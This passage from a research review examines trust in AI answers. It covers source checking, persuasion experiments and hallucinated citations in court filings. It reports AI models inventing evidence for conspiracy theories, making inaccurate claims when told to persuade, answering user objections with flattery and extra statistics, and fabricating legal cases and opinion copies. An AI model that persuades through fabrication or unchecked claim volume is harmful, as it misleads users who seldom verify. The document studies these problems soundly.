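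However, the invalid versions were less flawed than the paper's summary suggests. Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer. In five of the seven answers in this comparison, the replacement was a broken link, which people could discover only by clicking it. In the other two, it led to an irrelevant page. The result shows that people overlook a single bad link among good ones, but not that they would trust an answer whose links were all bad.

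The researchers had left two answers out of the comparison because Google's originals were already faulty. One, on how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Yet adding links significantly raised trust on three topics, including inflation. This may be the study's most telling result, because the links made people trust a wrong answer more.

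The effect of the AI label on trust is doubtful. It disappeared when Li and Aral ran a stricter test that compared it with the differences they would get by repeatedly assigning people to groups at random. The effect on sharing remained. The two groups also saw different layouts, so the label may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

The highlighting used orange for statements that conflicted with other web pages or had no support there, and green for statements with support. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence. But nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. Some answers had both colours and others only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If each version appeared about half the time, an average effect of −0.16 would mean that the version with both colours hardly lowered trust. The experiment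 therefore provides good evidence that orange highlighting reduces trust, but very little evidence about the effect of green. Lower trust may also have been appropriate, since orange marked claims with conflicting evidence.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

The two experiments' results on bad links seem to conflict. Random citations lowered trust compared with valid ones in Ding and colleagues' experiment, while invalid links made no clear difference in Li and Aral's, possibly because Ding and colleagues replaced every citation and Li and Aral replaced one. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Although 83 of the 197 people who got citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked at least one, they did so for only about one answer in ten. Both results fit the explanation that people usually react to the presence of links without checking what is behind them.

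Both effects of adding links are small. The increase of 0.39 points is about 4 percent of the range of the ten-point scale, and 0.09 is about 1.5 percent of the range of the seven-point scale. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer and found no significant difference in trust between answers with and without source icons. They could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral measured, but their result is still a reason not to exaggerate what links do.

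Neither experiment on links tested the most common fault, which is a citation that distorts its source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1 to 2 percent of citations from chatbots with web search were hallucinated, whereas Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, found that 30.6 percent distorted their sources. A working link to a page on the right subject should be harder to recognize as faulty than a broken link, so people would probably miss the fault at least as often.

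Trust ratings also don't show what people would do with an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, although they opened at least one source 22 to 28 percent of the time. Links could therefore raise the average trust rating and still help some people reject mistakes. However, the researchers in that experiment had made sure that the sources contained correct information, and the sources an AI links to in ordinary use may be wrong.

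Li and Aral found that people who got links spent about six seconds longer on each page and made about one extra click for every three pages. But the count includes every click on the page, even on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how often people opened a source. The extra attention also didn't help them notice bad links, since people whose first answer contained an invalid link didn't trust that answer, or later ones, significantly less.

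### How often people open sources

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they check answers some of the time, 14 said they always do and 39 said they never do. The most common method was looking for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the AI gave. These answers may well be honest, since "some of the time" includes checking one answer in fifty.

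People check few references even when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked about 12 percent. The students' satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The study is preliminary and very small, but larger studies suggest the same.

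*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked a source in an AI Overview on only about 1 percent of visits to pages that had an overview.

| Setting | What counts as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT answers | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
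| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Earlier experiment in *Show me the evidence* | Opening at least one source | 22–28% of the time |
| Chapekis and colleagues, Google searches | Clicking a source in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because moving a mouse takes much less effort than opening a page. The figure for Google also covers many searches where checking would be pointless, such as a search for a shop's opening hours. It is probably slightly too low, because the researchers collected the result pages in April, after the searches, and counted only the first three sources in each Overview.

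Chapekis and colleagues also found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits with an AI Overview and 15 percent without one. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of visits with an Overview and 16 percent without one. The differences remained after adjusting for the length and form of the query, but Google doesn't show Overviews at random, and questions that get one may need fewer clicks.

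*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension that randomly hid AI Overviews from some of them for two weeks. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72 percent when the Overview was visible and 54 percent when it was hidden. The groups behaved about the same on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page.

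Links inside the Overviews didn't make up for the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen report in a later summary of the experiment that these links accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks.

People don't always click a source to check the answer, and many of the clicks lost when Overviews appear would have come from people who only wanted the answer. Still, a reader who never leaves the results page can't notice that a source is outdated or about something else. Hiding the Overviews made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches, but this doesn't show that they were equally well informed, because someone who gets a convincing wrong answer has no reason to be dissatisfied.

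### Getting readers to check

Readers might be more likely to open a source when the answer is hedged. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study from November 2025, Sohn, Hong and Park gave people quiz questions with a chatbot's answers and a button for viewing the source. Half of the sources supported the answer and half were clearly unrelated. When the answer began with "I'm not sure", people opened the source 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent otherwise. After opening it, they accepted 58 percent of answers with a matching source and 16 percent of those with an unrelated one.

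The pilot had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Together, they imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted practically every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62 percent of answers with a matching one. Without opening the source, people shouldn't have been able to tell the two apart.

Sohn and colleagues also varied whether a source supported an answer separately from whether the answer was correct. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, balanced across the conditions, so an unrelated source was no sign of a wrong answer. People who rejected answers with unrelated sources were right to find them unsupported, but they would have rejected true answers along with false ones. The study offers a promising way to increase checking, but it doesn't show that people end up with better answers.

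Warren and colleagues tested a similar combination on a large scale. Some of their screenshots showed source icons with a sentence expressing doubt, for example that few sources gave the same instructions and the user should double-check. Others showed the icons with a confident sentence, the icons alone, or the chatbot's confidence as a label or percentage. Half of the answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

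Across all the formats that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence message only slightly higher than those with a low-confidence message, as intended (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). They could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 across the whole experiment. They saw only a screenshot, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the advice to double-check would have led anyone to do so.

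Some confidence messages may discourage checking. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees assumed that a very confident chatbot had already verified its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that came from the source.

General explanations of how AI search works don't seem to make people more cautious either. Li and Aral gave one group a short explanation adapted from Google's own. On average it had no effect on trust, and it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The explanation mentioned errors and bias, but it also described the answers as based on "high-quality web results".

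Showing readers the relevant passage beside the answer may work better than asking them to look for it. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence when they could expand it on the same page. In the tenancy case, though, an excerpt would help only if it came from the current version of the Code.

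## Why many claims persuade whether or not they are true

An excerpt beside an answer helps a reader check one claim, but a chatbot can make dozens of claims in a few minutes. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a text or conversation, is one of the strongest known predictors of how far AI shifts people's opinions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade, so it is only indirect evidence about honest mistakes.

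### Telling a model to use facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive chat.

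Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, while others added a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

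The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the chats and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate them from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The share was lower when they had told the most persuasive models to use facts:

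| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Accuracy fell even though the instruction was to provide high-quality facts. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. By a rough calculation, a person would have read about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of about 8 and 2.

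### Inaccuracy as a by-product

A model that has to produce many claims might get more of them wrong. Alternatively, false claims might persuade better because a model can invent exactly what its argument needs. The evidence favours the first explanation, but it isn't conclusive.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all the experimental conditions, however, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than those with the same total number of claims but fewer inaccurate ones.

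Training also affected accuracy and persuasion differently. When the researchers trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion barely changed. In another method, a second model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. Preference training can similarly reward answers that look right but are wrong.

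The experiments don't show why claims were less accurate when there were more of them. One likely reason is that a model uses the well-documented facts first and has to guess more as it adds claims.

### Debaters and canvassers

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who had good reason to be persuasive, since the best of them won prizes of up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text with a person or an AI about a British policy, without being told which.

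| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to rule out chance, and AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

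AI lost this lead when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. Without the limit, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With messages of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, margin of error about 1.7). The limit also cut claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well the chatbot understood them.

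Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. If people had been responding to accuracy, the number of accurate claims should have predicted the effect better. With only 13 averages, a few persuasive but inaccurate models could produce much of this difference, but accurate and inaccurate claims were themselves about equally associated with changes of opinion.

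People also had little sense of when they were reading falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. In a further experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity after the chat. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, so AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers to donations.

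Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

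### Why the number of claims might matter

Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may also be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular reader. Or readers may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. The sequel can't distinguish between these explanations.

Limiting the AI reduced the number of claims in its messages, but it also made the messages shorter and slower, which gave people more time to think of objections. When the researchers included both in the analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but that is a correlation. If the AI had been more persuasive than humans only because people had no time to think, its effect might have faded faster than the human one. It did not, though so little of either effect remained that the comparison is imprecise.

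In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 talk to people who believed a conspiracy theory and argue against it. Their belief fell by 10.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. When they told it to be brief, it used half as many words and made about 18 claims instead of 26, yet belief fell by 13.8 points.

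Claim density may still matter despite this last result, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. In the sequel with the debaters, AI lost about 4 points by going from 37 claims to 12. If the same proportional relationship held here, a drop from 26 to 18 would mean a loss of about 1.5 points, far too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment therefore shows that arguments need some factual content and don't have to be long, but the number of claims could still have a modest effect.

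### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In those conversations the model argued for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. The instructions allowed the model to lie, except in the truthful condition. Another model with web access checked the claims.

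| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to stay truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

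On average, the models could raise belief in a theory about as well as they could lower it, but large changes were more often toward the truth. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. People were much less willing to post in support of a theory than to believe it. Far fewer said they would share a supporting post after hearing a case against the theory, while a case in favour raised that number only slightly, if at all.

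Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

#### What an instruction to stay truthful changed

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and did not measurably weaken its arguments against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing accurate facts. In the rest, it was still 64 percent as persuasive as the standard model.

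The number of claims is not the only thing that matters. Conversations contained about 12 relevant, checkable claims on average with the truthfulness instruction and about 13 without it, but the instruction made the case for the theories much weaker. The political experiments probably had a different result because of the positions being argued. Both sides of a policy debate can usually find enough true facts, so inventing more adds little. A conspiracy theory has fewer true facts to support it, and the fact-check rated 91 percent of the participants' theories as false.

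True claims could still mislead. In the quarter of truth-constrained conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. A model can mislead with true claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a reader who checked every sentence might find no errors and still reach a false conclusion.

#### Correction afterwards

One participant was 49 percent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It dropped to 10 percent after the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation rebutted the false claims.

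The average results were similar but less dramatic. In the experiment without safeguards, correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, belief ended 3.2 points below where it started.

These corrections came immediately, addressed the specific claims each person had read, and followed an announcement that the AI had misled them. A tenant who gets an outdated answer from a chatbot is unlikely to receive such a correction.

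Without outside feedback, people may keep trusting an assistant that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI. When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48 percent. People had little knowledge of their own to check the AI against, because the questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47 percent right when choosing between two answers.

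### When users object

Users often test an answer by questioning the chatbot about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried this with GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, describes large volumes of unrequested data and analysis. An objection can therefore produce more claims without any independent evidence, leaving the user with more to check.

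Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The smaller figure may cover only those who tried to validate the answers. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the study used the GPT-4 of 2023 and that its task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection matters because it is reasonable to defend a sound recommendation with more data. Walsh also does not report how often consultants accepted a wrong answer after objecting. The study is better evidence of how that model responded to pressure than of how often its responses misled anyone. The study's advice to check facts outside the chat still makes sense.

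### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. Such a label doesn't seem to make people much harder to persuade, though it gives them information they may want.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages in favour of a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some got no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Nearly 95 percent of those who got the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label can't explain the lack of a significant difference.

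In conversations with a chatbot, people usually know that it is AI anyway. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels with 1,500 British adults:

| What people saw | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions | 6.3 |

Almost everyone in the group without a label knew they had talked to a chatbot. People given the longer disclosure learned something new, including that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no clear effect from telling people only that the AI would try to change their minds, but their result was too imprecise to rule out that this halved the AI's persuasive effect. Disclosing intent would do little about unintentional errors, since a chatbot that repeats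 an expired rule has no persuasive goal to disclose.

Labels and warnings can lower trust without changing what people do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent after learning it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. But in another experiment in the survey, arguments with an AI label were significantly less persuasive. In Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, the label lowered trust only slightly, if at all.

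In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A plain AI label had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust and made the chatbot seem less objective. But people remained about as convinced that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

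A small loss of trust in AI may barely reduce persuasion, because persuasion depends only partly on trust. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 2.1 points more belief change. People with low trust still changed their belief by 10.7 points. If that relationship is causal, a label that lowered trust by half a point would reduce belief change by only about one point.

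### Outside paid conversations

All these experiments gave people a reason to keep reading. Researchers chose the topic or asked participants to name one, paid them to discuss it, and measured the result shortly afterwards. Many also chose issues on which people had weak opinions. In ordinary use, people may rarely read a long argument from a chatbot.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy moved another group's opinions by 0.36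 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Even people who did see one changed their opinions by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot was openly persuasive, so they had much less room for facts and arguments.

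These results are a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could quietly change many votes. They are less reassuring about wrong answers to questions that users choose to ask. A tenant who asks whether his objection is valid has already raised the subject, and he is likely to read a long answer because he needs to know.

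## What got past lawyers, courts and publishers, and what duties to check achieved

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for the authorities it cites, whereas a tenant has no duty to check what a chatbot tells him. The other side and the judge can also look up those authorities. Court records therefore show what happens when several readers are supposed to check text that contains convincing errors.

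In *Mata v. Avianca*, the other side and the court caught fake decisions that the lawyers' own check had missed. According to Charlotin's entry, the lawyers said they had used ChatGPT because their research subscription had limited access to federal cases. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written the copies, so they were not evidence that the decisions were real.

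Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of an opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

### What the Charlotin database counts

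Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025. He wanted to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

| Date | Decisions worldwide | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 486 | 324 |
| Around the end of 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | |
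| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | |

The first row comes from Cronkite News (2025), the second from the Bloomberg article *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and the October 2026 figures from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Many of the 2,334 decisions record a warning rather than a punishment.

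The database misses errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but didn't write about. It also covers some countries better than others. Robert reports that American cases are easier to find because court information is more accessible there, so the large American share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

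Often nobody knows which tool produced an error, or even whether a tool did. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 466 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted citing two nonexistent cases but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that another company's tracker still listed generative AI as the system involved.

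### Why it gives no error rate

Calculating an error rate from the count would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI and how many errors went unnoticed. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings and gets a tiny rate. But as Clio acknowledges, the known cases include only errors that somebody caught, and the 200 million filings include those written without AI.

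In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. About 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT.

A wrong page number can make a citation defective even if a reader could still find the right case, so the 6 percent figure isn't the share of citations that refer to invented cases. Sobel and colleagues also found it very hard to tell hallucinations from human mistakes at scale, so a modest number of invented cases could go unnoticed among the ordinary errors. The data also end before 2026, the year of more than half the decisions in Charlotin's database. The study is good evidence that AI had not overwhelmed the courts with bad citations by 2025, but it can't show that the number of invented cases was negligible.

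### Who made the errors, and what kind

Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, and their share has barely changed:

| American entries | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented people | 189 (58%) | 885 (59%) |
| Lawyers | 128 (40%) | 587 (39%) |
| All | 324 | 1,492 |

Court cases over AI errors in filings mostly involve small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025, which involved 129 firms and public bodies. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn had no figures on how many filings small firms submit, so the study doesn't establish that they make more of these errors per filing. The cases also involved very large firms, including K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

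Demir, drawing on Charlotin's database, reported 933 matters in which a real authority did not support the point it was cited for. These made up 42 percent of the database's entries at the time, and many of them also involved invented cases. The other 58 percent included false quotations and other categories as well as invented cases.

The categories often overlap. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 42 list something fabricated, usually a case, and 28 list a misrepresented authority. All but two of those 28 also list something fabricated, and one of the two contained a false quotation.

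People who file AI text unchecked may tend to make both errors. A court may also start reading the real cases closely only after it finds a fake one. When a filing only misdescribes a real case, the court has little reason to suspect AI, so the decision may never qualify for the database. Commercial research tools often misdescribed real decisions when Magesh and colleagues tested them, so the 933 matters are probably a small part of the total.

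### Checks that failed

American courts rely heavily on each side to find the other's mistakes. That safeguard weakens when both sides use AI. Amir (2026) reports in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

A defence lawyer's brief in a New Mexico murder appeal included testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. Looking up every case cited in the brief would not have exposed the invented witnesses. Finding them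 required comparing the brief with the trial record.

In *United States v. Farris*, a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel contained false quotations. The Sixth Circuit warned in that appeal that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", Vaquill reports. The warning matters because a lawyer might reasonably expect a legal publisher's product to need less checking than a chatbot.

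A correction can leave the worst part of an error in place. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants reported fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the other side's brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

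This arguably made the brief more misleading, because a false paraphrase is harder to catch than a false quotation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had cited those cases to support. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup. Techdirt reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

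### Judges, prosecutors and publishers

An error in a judge's ruling is more serious than one in a brief, because the ruling decides the case and other courts may rely on it. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, decided in May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry lists a fabricated case and a misrepresented legal rule. It names both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI, but marks that use as implied. Bloomberg Government reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized two other judges for publishing rulings with errors caused by AI hallucinations.

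Public prosecutors have made the same mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI, and a ban on chatbots might not have prevented the error.

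In publishing, a false statement can reach readers without passing anyone who has a duty to check it. In a June 2026 article that Techdirt carried, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom existed. He listed their names with links to the stories. EFF could spot the fakes immediately because it knows its staff, but an ordinary reader would have had to look up each name.

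After briefly loading the invented *Varghese* decision as if it were real, Westlaw and Lexis began putting a notice on decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. By 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library had found 889 decisions with such a notice on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Apart from Judge Castel, only one court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer over hallucinated cases. The notices may have helped, but few lawyers would have relied on a case as notorious as *Varghese* anyway, so a less famous fake would be a better test.

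### Fines, referrals and filing rules

Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the right to practise before a court. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a dollar amount in 158. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette*. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

Courts also vary in how they treat similar errors. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes more lenient courts, including a Seventh Circuit panel whose dissenting judge complained of "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations.

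A client can still win despite a lawyer's errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. This seems fair to the client, who usually had no part in the mistake.

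Several courts have tied the penalty to what the lawyer did after someone noticed the errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty on each lawyer and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It suggested that earlier disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty. This gives lawyers more reason to admit errors quickly than to check before they file.

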